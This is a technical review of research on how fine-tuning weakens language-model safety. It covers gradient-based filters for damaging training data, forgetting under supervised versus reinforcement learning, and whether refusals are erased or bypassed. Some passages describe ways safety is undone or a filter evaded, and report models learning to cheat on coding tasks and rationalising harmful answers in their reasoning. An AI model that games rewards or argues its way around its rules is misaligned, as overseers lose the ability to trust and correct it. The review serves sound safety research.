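How well SQSD separates the training examples depends heavily on the model state used to calculate the scores. When the researchers used states where safety was less sensitive to movement along the two directions, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored subsets fell from 68.7 to 37.3 points. The paper's mathematical justification doesn't fully cover the choice of state. It assumes that the danger direction starts from the state where the gradient is measured, but SQSD measures the direction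 from the original model and the gradient at a later checkpoint. The justification also applies a first-order approximation across an entire fine-tuning run.

Reddy and colleagues found clearer evidence that gradients from the model before fine-tuning can miss damaging examples. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers that the fine-tuned models gave. They calculated the probability that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With gradients from the fine-tuned models, the probability was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. With gradients from the original models, it was 0.431 for Mistral, slightly worse than guessing,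 and 0.552 for Qwen.

Gradients computed at the start of fine-tuning can also mispredict how ordinary data affects safety. He and colleagues found that the gradients of random examples had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with those of harmful examples. By the first-order rule, a small step on such data should make harmful answers less likely, yet training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13.0%.

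Calculating scores on one model and reusing them for another would save compute, and this has often worked. SQSD scores from Qwen3-8B ranked subsets of Dolly correctly for Llama 3.1 8B and for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, apart from one tie. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the ASR was 28.9% for the highest-scored subset and 2.0% for the lowest. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 with their 0.6-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight H100 processors, and the same filtered dataset helped models from three families.

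The insecure-code signal was less reliable across models. The fine-tuned Mistral model still mostly ranked the insecure code as more dangerous than the secure code when the harmful answers came from Qwen, with a score of 0.832. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.247 with Mistral's harmful answers, so it mostly ranked the secure code as more dangerous.

### Can a few prompts stand for alignment?

GradShield needed only one reference request in its own tests. Hu and colleagues scored 500 training examples with each of ten harmful requests, and the scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. But all ten came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests for the safety test. Their agreement doesn't show that scores from any of them would identify training examples that make a model less honest or more likely to give bad medical advice.

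Another limitation is that the filter relies on two possible first words. Hu and colleagues tested one way to evade it, making every harmful answer begin with "I can help with this", and the filter still cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7%. They did not test models that reason before answering, whose first word may reveal little about whether they will comply.

The choice of test requests can also change how good a ranking looks. In one SQSD setting, training Qwen3-8B on the middle subset of Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 18.7% on the main test but 76.0% on AdvBench. The subset that SQSD had scored as most dangerous gave a lower rate on AdvBench, 70.0%.

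A much larger reference set doesn't remove the problem if it contains only one kind of example. Reddy and colleagues compared training data to unsafe answers but not to refusals. Their filter removed 39% and 41% of two Tulu 3 subsets that consist largely of safety training, about twice the overall rate. One removed example was a plain refusal of an illegal request. He and colleagues had a similar problem when they left out refusals, although Reddy and colleagues' models still became harder to attack. Reddy and colleagues did not test the filter on other failures, such as telling users what they want to hear.

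### Do the effects of examples add up?

Each score estimates the effect of removing one example, but a filter removes many at once. Hu and colleagues prove that the effect of leaving one example out of training is approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients, averaged over the model's states during training. The error grows with the number of training steps times the square of the learning rate, so the estimate gets worse as training gets longer. Their practical score also replaces the average with the inner product at the start of training.

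Leave-one-out effects can be misleading even when the effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose a logistic model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a logit of 4.6, and each of 100 harmful examples lowers the logit by 0.1. Training on all of them lowers the logit to −5.4 and the refusal rate to 0.45%. Leaving out any one example raises the rate only to 0.50%, so no single example seems to matter, but leaving out all 100 keeps the rate at 99%. Calculating the scores on the original model avoids this problem because its refusal rate has not yet fallen close to zero.

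Scores from the original model can still miss damage that examples cause only in combination. In the earlier example of curvature, x and y started at zero, safety depended only on x, and the fine-tuning loss was −y + cxy. Suppose one training example contributes −y and another contributes cxy. Training on the first alone changes only y, and training on the second alone changes nothing because its gradient is zero at the start. Training on both moves x and damages safety, although neither example's starting gradient has a component along x.

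Removing more data doesn't always help. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% with nothing removed to 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. They think that past a certain point the filter starts removing data that supports safety. That would be consistent with the effects of individual examples adding up, but a ranking alone doesn't show where that point is. They found it only by training models on several versions of the dataset.

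Filtering would also offer limited protection if nearly all ordinary examples do some damage. Guo and colleagues found that even the 100 Alpaca examples with the least measured gradient conflict raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B to between 52.7% and 70.6%. But their two rankings may have measured conflict poorly. One compared gradients only with those of harmful answers, as He and colleagues did in the version of their method that failed. In that version, the lowest-ranked examples produced a similar ASR of 53.1%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes the other ranking as depending on an example's gradient size and answer length, neither of which measures conflict with safety.

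SQSD found much safer subsets for the same model. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scored examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 0.4% to 13.8%, depending on the dataset and the danger direction. With scores from Qwen3-8B, the ASR was 28.0%. The SQSD runs used LoRA, whereas Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, so some of the difference may come from the training method rather than the choice of examples.

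## Does change in a model's outputs predict forgetting better than change in its parameters?

A Fisher matrix estimates how much a change in a model's parameters changes its outputs. Someone who has both the old model and the new one can compare their outputs directly. In a small network, this direct comparison predicted forgetting much better than any measure of parameter change did. The evidence from language models is weaker and mostly concerns outputs on the new task, which may reveal little about refusals.

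### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The idea came from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. Other models produced the examples for supervised fine-tuning, with DeepSeek R1 writing the maths solutions. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

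To compare forgetting at similar gains on the new task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each training method reached. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on earlier abilities stayed almost level, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting for similar gains. The difference was largest in maths, where supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced earlier abilities even when the gains were small. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry gave the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

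### The ParityMNIST experiment

To find out what determines how much a network forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. In language tasks too, many different ways of answering can score equally well.

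The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, and forgetting was the accuracy it lost on clothing. One version of supervised fine-tuning labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each group. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit.

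Forgetting from both methods fell on a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence of each network's old outputs from its new ones, averaged over digit images. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The table shows how well other measures predicted forgetting on the small task.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
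| KL divergence of old outputs from new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of new outputs from old | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted distance between old and new weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change (the most it can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Straight-line distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
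| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The advantage of output measures came mainly from KL divergence, which rises sharply when a previously likely output becomes very unlikely. The straight-line distance between output distributions predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures did. Shenfeld and colleagues made this full comparison only on ParityMNIST, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

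They also tested a suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. It only appeared to change fewer weights because their 16-bit number format rounded away very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

In a separate analysis of gradient conflict, the researchers compared the change in the weights at each training step with the gradient of the clothing loss. Steps that changed the digit outputs more tended to point more strongly in the direction that raised the clothing loss. The researchers had no explanation for this correlation.

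### Training on the closest correct labels

If KL divergence determines forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should cause very little forgetting when its labels are as close as possible to the network's existing outputs. ParityMNIST is simple enough that those labels can be found exactly. For example, if the starting network sees an image of a 4 and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, the closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd labels and scales the even ones up to 0.2 each. Its divergence from the starting distribution is log(0.2/0.18), or 0.11. Always answering 0 is also correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.18), or 1.71.

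Shenfeld and colleagues called training on labels drawn from the closest distribution "oracle" supervised fine-tuning. It retained more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off of any method they tried. In another test, a network that learned from the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the outputs a network ends up with, whichever algorithm produced them. (The appendix defines the oracle labels with the divergence in the opposite direction, which would make it infinite for every candidate. The proofs use the direction given here.)

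The same calculation suggests why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones produces exactly the rescaled distribution. Reinforcement learning does something similar at each step, using the model's current outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the distribution closest to the starting model's among those that always earn the reward. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

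An experiment that compared four training methods on the chemistry questions supports this explanation. Two methods were on-policy, meaning the model trained on its own current outputs, and two used fixed data. In one method of each pair, the model also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods changed the model's outputs less and caused less forgetting, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

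### The inputs used to measure the change

By the quadratic rule, a Fisher-weighted distance approximates KL divergence for small changes, on the inputs used to compute the Fisher matrix. Shenfeld and colleagues used the old task's inputs, where the forgetting happens. Their distance predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58, even though using those inputs should have made it the more relevant measure.

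One likely reason is that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold. Using only the diagonal would have added more error, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did so. It also doesn't report the KL divergence itself on clothing images, which would show how much of the failure came from the approximation. Without that figure, the comparison of 0.96 with 0.58 changes both the type of measure and the inputs.

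They chose new-task inputs for convenience, because nobody can test everything a large model learned earlier. But a low divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee a low divergence elsewhere. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, both starting at zero. The logit for a correct maths answer is u − v, and the logit for refusing a harmful request is 4.6 + v. The table gives the divergences of the old outputs from the new for three possible results of training on maths.

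| u | v | Correct maths answers | Refusals | Divergence on maths | Divergence on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 99% | – | – |
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 99% | 0.51 | 0 |
| −2.4 | −4.6 | 90% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 99% | 99% | 1.61 | 0 |

Two of the trained models have the same divergence on maths, but one still refuses 99% of harmful requests and the other refuses only half. The model with the largest divergence on maths has lost no safety. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only if models that change more on that task also tend to change more elsewhere, as they did in ParityMNIST.

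For refusal, the right inputs are easy to find, because collections of harmful requests already exist. *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned models on benign examples that its method had rated as either high or low risk to safety, then measured their token-by-token divergence from the aligned model on harmful requests. After training on the low-risk examples, the divergence stayed very small. The Overlap Score also uses safety data, but it uses the weights to estimate the change in outputs instead of measuring it.

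Even on harmful requests, a large divergence doesn't always mean the model has become less safe. A model that still refuses but rewords all its refusals also has a large divergence. A model that goes from refusing 50% of requests to refusing 99% has a divergence of 1.61, compared with 0.64 for the reverse change. A low divergence on these requests is therefore reassuring, but if it is high, someone needs to read the answers to tell whether safety got worse.

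### On-policy data and separate modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they explained this in terms of the divergence between the model and the target it is learning, rather than between the model and its starting point.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence of the target from the model. This heavily penalises giving low probability to anything the target makes likely, so the model spreads its probability across the whole target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, and its target is the starting model reweighted toward high rewards. The model can then concentrate its probability on one part of the target and leave out the rest. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to erase old abilities more readily.

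Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, and they trained each model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak, compared with 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning. When the model had two peaks, supervised fine-tuning pulled probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to the new task and left the old peak largely intact. A language model probably resembles the two-peak case more closely because it has many abilities. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task lay further from the model's second peak.

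In experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on those questions but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's relative scoring also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data.

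One of their results conflicts with the oracle experiment. They had each starting model answer the training prompts, kept the correct answers, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. These answers are samples from the correct distribution closest to the starting model, so by the reasoning in *RL's Razor* they should have caused little forgetting. Instead, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge this way. Its divergence from the starting model was also large, at 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Training on answers from a distribution close to the starting model evidently doesn't keep the trained model close to it, perhaps because the model overfits the few answers it sees for each prompt. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

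Chen and colleagues also tested KL divergence as a predictor. Across all their models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks makes a strong correlation harder to get, because divergences reached 1,255 on an arithmetic game but stayed below 50 on general knowledge. Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Between the two forms of supervised fine-tuning, however, the model with the larger divergence sometimes forgot less. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which presents the two papers side by side, calls new-task divergence "a powerful instrument for estimating forgetting". That description fits the results within a single task better than comparisons between tasks.

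### How much depends on the learning rate?

Both explanations start from the finding that supervised fine-tuning causes a lot of forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this forgetting comes from the training settings. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama models, then ran supervised fine-tuning again with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each cell in the table gives the change in points on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks.

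| Model and new task | Supervised, higher rate | Supervised, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting in every case, though GRPO still retained slightly more in the smaller model. Joshi and colleagues took the higher rate from the original experiment's released training script, which used 0.00005 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a rate ten times lower for the same experiment.

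These results are evidence against the claim that retention requires on-policy data, but they don't refute the link between KL divergence and forgetting. A lower learning rate may reduce forgetting because it changes the outputs less. Joshi and colleagues didn't measure the divergence, so their experiments can't test this explanation. They also didn't repeat the experiments in *RL's Razor*, which had already tried learning rates and batch sizes as low as some of those that protected the Llama models. Poor settings are therefore not an obvious explanation for the forgetting in those experiments.

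They looked for warning signs of forgetting that don't require testing old abilities. Neither the loss on the new task nor several measures of how far the weights had moved differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. Simple weight measures also predicted forgetting poorly on ParityMNIST, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments the size of the weight changes predicted it moderately well.

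### Tests on safety behaviour

The language-model benchmarks in *RL's Razor* covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following, but not refusal. Four of the six had fixed answer options, and Joshi and colleagues found that tests of this kind miss much of the damage. At their highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers, including the safety tests, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

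Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, but averaged their results with those for other abilities. Joshi and colleagues report safety results separately, for both supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, so the data is on-policy. It then learns to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself that has seen a correct example. The table shows changes in Qwen2.5 14B, with settings chosen to balance learning and retention. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's defences, started at 32.8%.

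| New task | Method | Average of nine earlier abilities | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | −1.3 | −7.9 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | −3.1 | −13.8 |
| Tool use | Supervised | −1.6 | −6.2 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | −2.0 | −9.6 |
| Law | Supervised | −5.3 | −17.7 |
| Law | Self-distillation | −3.0 | −16.1 |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell much more than the average in every row, and on-policy training didn't reliably help. Self-distillation reduced resistance more than supervised fine-tuning did after training on chemistry and tool use, and slightly less after training on law. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The larger model's resistance to plainer harmful requests fell less, by 1.7 to 6.4 points.

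Reinforcement learning looks more favourable in a direct test. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code, using five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average with reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points with supervised fine-tuning.

The average for reinforcement learning includes models that weren't very safe to begin with. One of them, a maths model without instruction tuning, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of requests from BeaverTails, the largest prompt set, before any further training. The three models that started from instruction-tuned versions all got slightly worse on that set. Two went from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1%, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 9.9% to 15.7%. The largest model's results on the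 four smaller sets were mixed. Reinforcement learning did much less damage on BeaverTails than supervised training did in two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter original, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%. But other groups trained those two on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning preserves safety if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. They assume that training can change a model's outputs for one prompt without affecting its outputs for others. In a real network, the same weights produce the outputs for every prompt, so training on maths can still affect refusals. Their bound for cases without independence can also be too loose to be useful. If half of a model's reasoning paths succeed and training moves all the probability onto those, the bound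 allows safety to fall from 100% to zero.

### Alignment training followed by more reinforcement learning

These experiments reward a model for solving problems, which doesn't require it to break any rule. Reinforcement learning offers much less protection when the reward favours bad behaviour. If only harmful answers earn a reward, a model that always earns it can never refuse. For a model that originally refuses 99% of the time, the closest output distribution with no refusals has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, from the original, so successful training has to move the model at least that far.

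Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They first trained it to follow a constitution, a document of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalise it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained model gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of new rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By 120 steps, the two models' rates were about equal. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of seriously harmful answers still reached 65%.

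The constitution training slowed the change, but not because of its rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule took about as long to change. Some other effects of the training lasted better. After the same reinforcement learning, lying on a separate honesty test barely rose in the models with constitution training, compared with the original model. A second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models with constitution training learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on unrelated writing tasks.

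Evidence on less hostile training is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite reports that the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under reinforcement learning for capabilities. They also cite a report that some effects of alignment training were lost during later capability training.

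In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make alignment more durable from the start. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other alignment tests, the resulting model beat one trained with the same computing power. When they then fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model trained on these traits kept higher alignment scores and lost less of its earlier performance. This fine-tuning result doesn't show how the model would fare under reinforcement learning that rewards misconduct.

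In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the models' reasoning still referred to the rules they were breaking. For 92% of the harmful answers from models with constitution training, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34%, and its reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

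## Is the alignment training erased or only bypassed?

A model that starts answering harmful requests may have lost what alignment training taught it, or it may have kept that learning and stopped acting on it. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the models' reasoning still cited the rules that their answers broke, which suggests that the models had kept the learning. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the refusal rate alone, so they examine the model's internal states or test how quickly the old behaviour comes back.

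Different changes to a model can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose a model's logit for refusing is wh − c, where h is an internal signal of harm (1 for harmful requests, 0 for harmless ones), w is how strongly that signal drives refusal, and c is a general tendency to comply. With w = 9.2 and c = 4.6, the model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Further training could cut refusals of harmful requests to 50% by halving h on those requests, halving w, or doubling c. In a real model, h depends on a lot of knowledge about what is dangerous, so restoring it could take many examples. A few examples could be enough to restore w or c, because each applies to every request.

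### Collapse after 100 ordinary examples

Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case that fine-tuning bypasses alignment. They tested three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the released chat model, one with extra training on 256 safety examples (Align-256), and one with extra training on about 10,000 (Align-10k). They then trained all the weights of each version on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca or Dolly for only 25 steps (five passes in batches of 20). The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over two seeds, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

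| Model | Before (%) | After 100 Alpaca examples (%) | After 100 Dolly examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama, Align-10k | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

A perfect score before fine-tuning didn't predict a good score afterwards. The Align-256 models started at 0% but ended with higher rates than the released models. Changing the alignment method didn't help much either. A Llama model aligned with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0%.

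Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild, which is true of Qwen but less so of Llama. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the Qwen models lost 3 to 5 points and the Llama models lost 14 to 16. The learning rate was 0.00005, the same high rate at which Joshi and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter Llama forget heavily, so some of the collapse may come from settings that damage many abilities at once. When the released Llama model was trained with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate was only 2.4% and its MMLU score barely changed, but after 5,000 examples its attack success rate reached 44.8%.

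To test whether gradient conflict causes the collapse, the researchers used two published rankings to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table gives the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama.

| Model | Random examples (%) | Least conflict, He and colleagues' ranking (%) | Least conflict, second ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.20 | 52.70 | 66.67 |
| Align-256 | 83.00 | 54.20 | 61.82 |
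| Align-10k | 63.40 | 54.55 | 70.61 |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. In the sixth, the low-conflict examples did more damage, with an attack success rate of 70.61% against 63.40%. That difference could easily be chance, since the same model had a rate of 59.6% after 100 Alpaca examples in the main experiment.

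The experiment shows that these two filters don't protect a model, but gradient conflict could still cause much of the damage. Both rankings are doubtful measures of conflict, as the earlier discussion of training examples explained, and examples with little conflict at the first step can develop more by the twenty-fifth. The paper's introduction treats these results as ruling out conflict as the primary cause, but a later section says only that conflict affects how severe the damage is, which fits the numbers better.

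### Sharper curvature or less confident refusals?

Guo and colleagues propose a different explanation, that pre-training already gives a model representations of harmful content and alignment training adds a route from those representations to a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning then disrupts this route near the output. They looked for signs of this by computing an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The largest eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the refusals are to a small change in the weights, made in the direction that affects the refusals most.

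In the released Llama model, this sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, especially near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the top direction accounted for 72% of the sum of the first 64 eigenvalues, compared with 22% for science questions. The Align-10k training then lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer. In a model trained on the science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the last-layer value only 1.2-fold.

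More confident refusals could produce the hundredfold drop by themselves. In the logistic model used earlier, raising the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the empirical Fisher value from 0.01 to 0.0001. The 100 prompts came from Align-10k's training data, so the model was probably very confident on them. If the probability then fell from 0.99 to 0.967, the empirical value would rise about 11-fold, while the true Fisher value would rise only about threefold.

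The behavioural results also suggest that the drop was not a real gain in robustness. The same fine-tuning raised ASR by 60 points for Align-10k and 69 points for the released model. The difference should have been far larger if Align-10k had been a hundred times less sensitive to changes in its weights.

Confidence doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. A larger error at the output scales up the gradients in every layer by a similar factor, so it can't easily account for a rise in the last layer alongside a fall in the middle ones. This contrast is the best Fisher evidence for a change near the output. The comparison with science questions is weaker evidence because the science model still answered 77% of them correctly after fine-tuning, so its errors had probably grown less than those of a model that had stopped refusing. Sampling answers from the model, or dividing out the size of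 the error as Wiest did, would help separate curvature from confidence, but the paper reports neither check. It also measures the last-layer rise only after the collapse, so the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

### Tracing the refusal through the layers

Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine how the models process harmful requests. This method converts the internal state after each layer into next-token scores (logits), as if that layer were the last. At the position where the answer begins, they took the highest logit among a set of refusal words and subtracted the highest among a set of compliance words. In Align-10k, this refusal margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative.

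They then tested cause and effect with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another partway through the computation. Copying the aligned model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model closed 96.9% of the gap between their refusal margins. If the aligned model had a margin of 5 and the fine-tuned one −3, for example, this would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to about 4.75. The reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative.

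That figure is little evidence of where the damage occurred. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores follow the last layer, so copying the aligned model's state there is almost the same as copying its first word. The result would be close to 100% even if all the damage had happened in the first layer. Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the fine-tuned model's remaining layers still process the copied state. These patches had a smaller effect, which grew with depth. This suggests that later layers contribute to the change.

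Cao and colleagues found signs of it earlier in the network. They applied their harmfulness classifiers, fitted on the original models, at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token between the request and the answer. At the last request token, the classifiers' separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of its original value in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

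Just before the answer, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. In five of the eight model groups, the two sets of fine-tuned models had already diverged by halfway through the layers. The less separation remained, the more compliance tended to rise (rank correlation −0.87).

The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models went on to answer had a median position of 0.95 at the end of the request. Just before the answer, their median was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests the models refused. In the example at the start of this section, this would correspond to an intact h and a smaller w.

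A classifier can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The near-perfect results also depended partly on the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from other sources, the classifiers were weaker even in the original models. Models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request.

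If a model still recognizes harmful requests, that also doesn't show that its alignment training survived, because this ability comes mostly from pre-training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. The base models' internal states already distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and post-training didn't consistently improve this. In all 18 pairs, though, the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token position separately) pushed the output more strongly toward refusal words on harmful requests after post-training. The median share of this push that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

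A fine-tuned model could therefore recognise every harmful request and still have lost everything that alignment training added. The classifier results show that the model still has the concept of harm, at least on the requests tested. They don't show whether fine-tuning removed the link from that concept to refusal or whether a stronger tendency to comply overrides it.

### What quick recovery shows

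Guo and colleagues restored their models' refusals with few safety examples. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Making the answer start with "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% for Llama's Align-10k version and from 85.7% to 34.9% for Align-256. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed opening contains no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must still be in the model.

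But the same trick works on base models, which never had alignment training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested it on two of them. Starting the answer with "I apologize" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 14.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 14.1% for Gemma-7B. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Ordinary text that begins this way rarely goes on to fulfil the request, and a model can learn that pattern from pre-training alone, so the test can't show whether any alignment training survived.

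Recovery with 10 examples needs a similar control. Psychologists use "savings" to mean how much less practice it takes to relearn something than to learn it the first time. If a model needed 100 examples to learn to refuse and 10 to relearn, the savings would be 90%. If a base model could also learn to refuse from 10 examples, the savings would be zero and the fast recovery would not be evidence of surviving alignment. Guo and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so they might learn to refuse quickly too.

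*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. "Spurious forgetting" is their term for a drop in performance even though the underlying knowledge remains. They trained a model on the details of 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on answering questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

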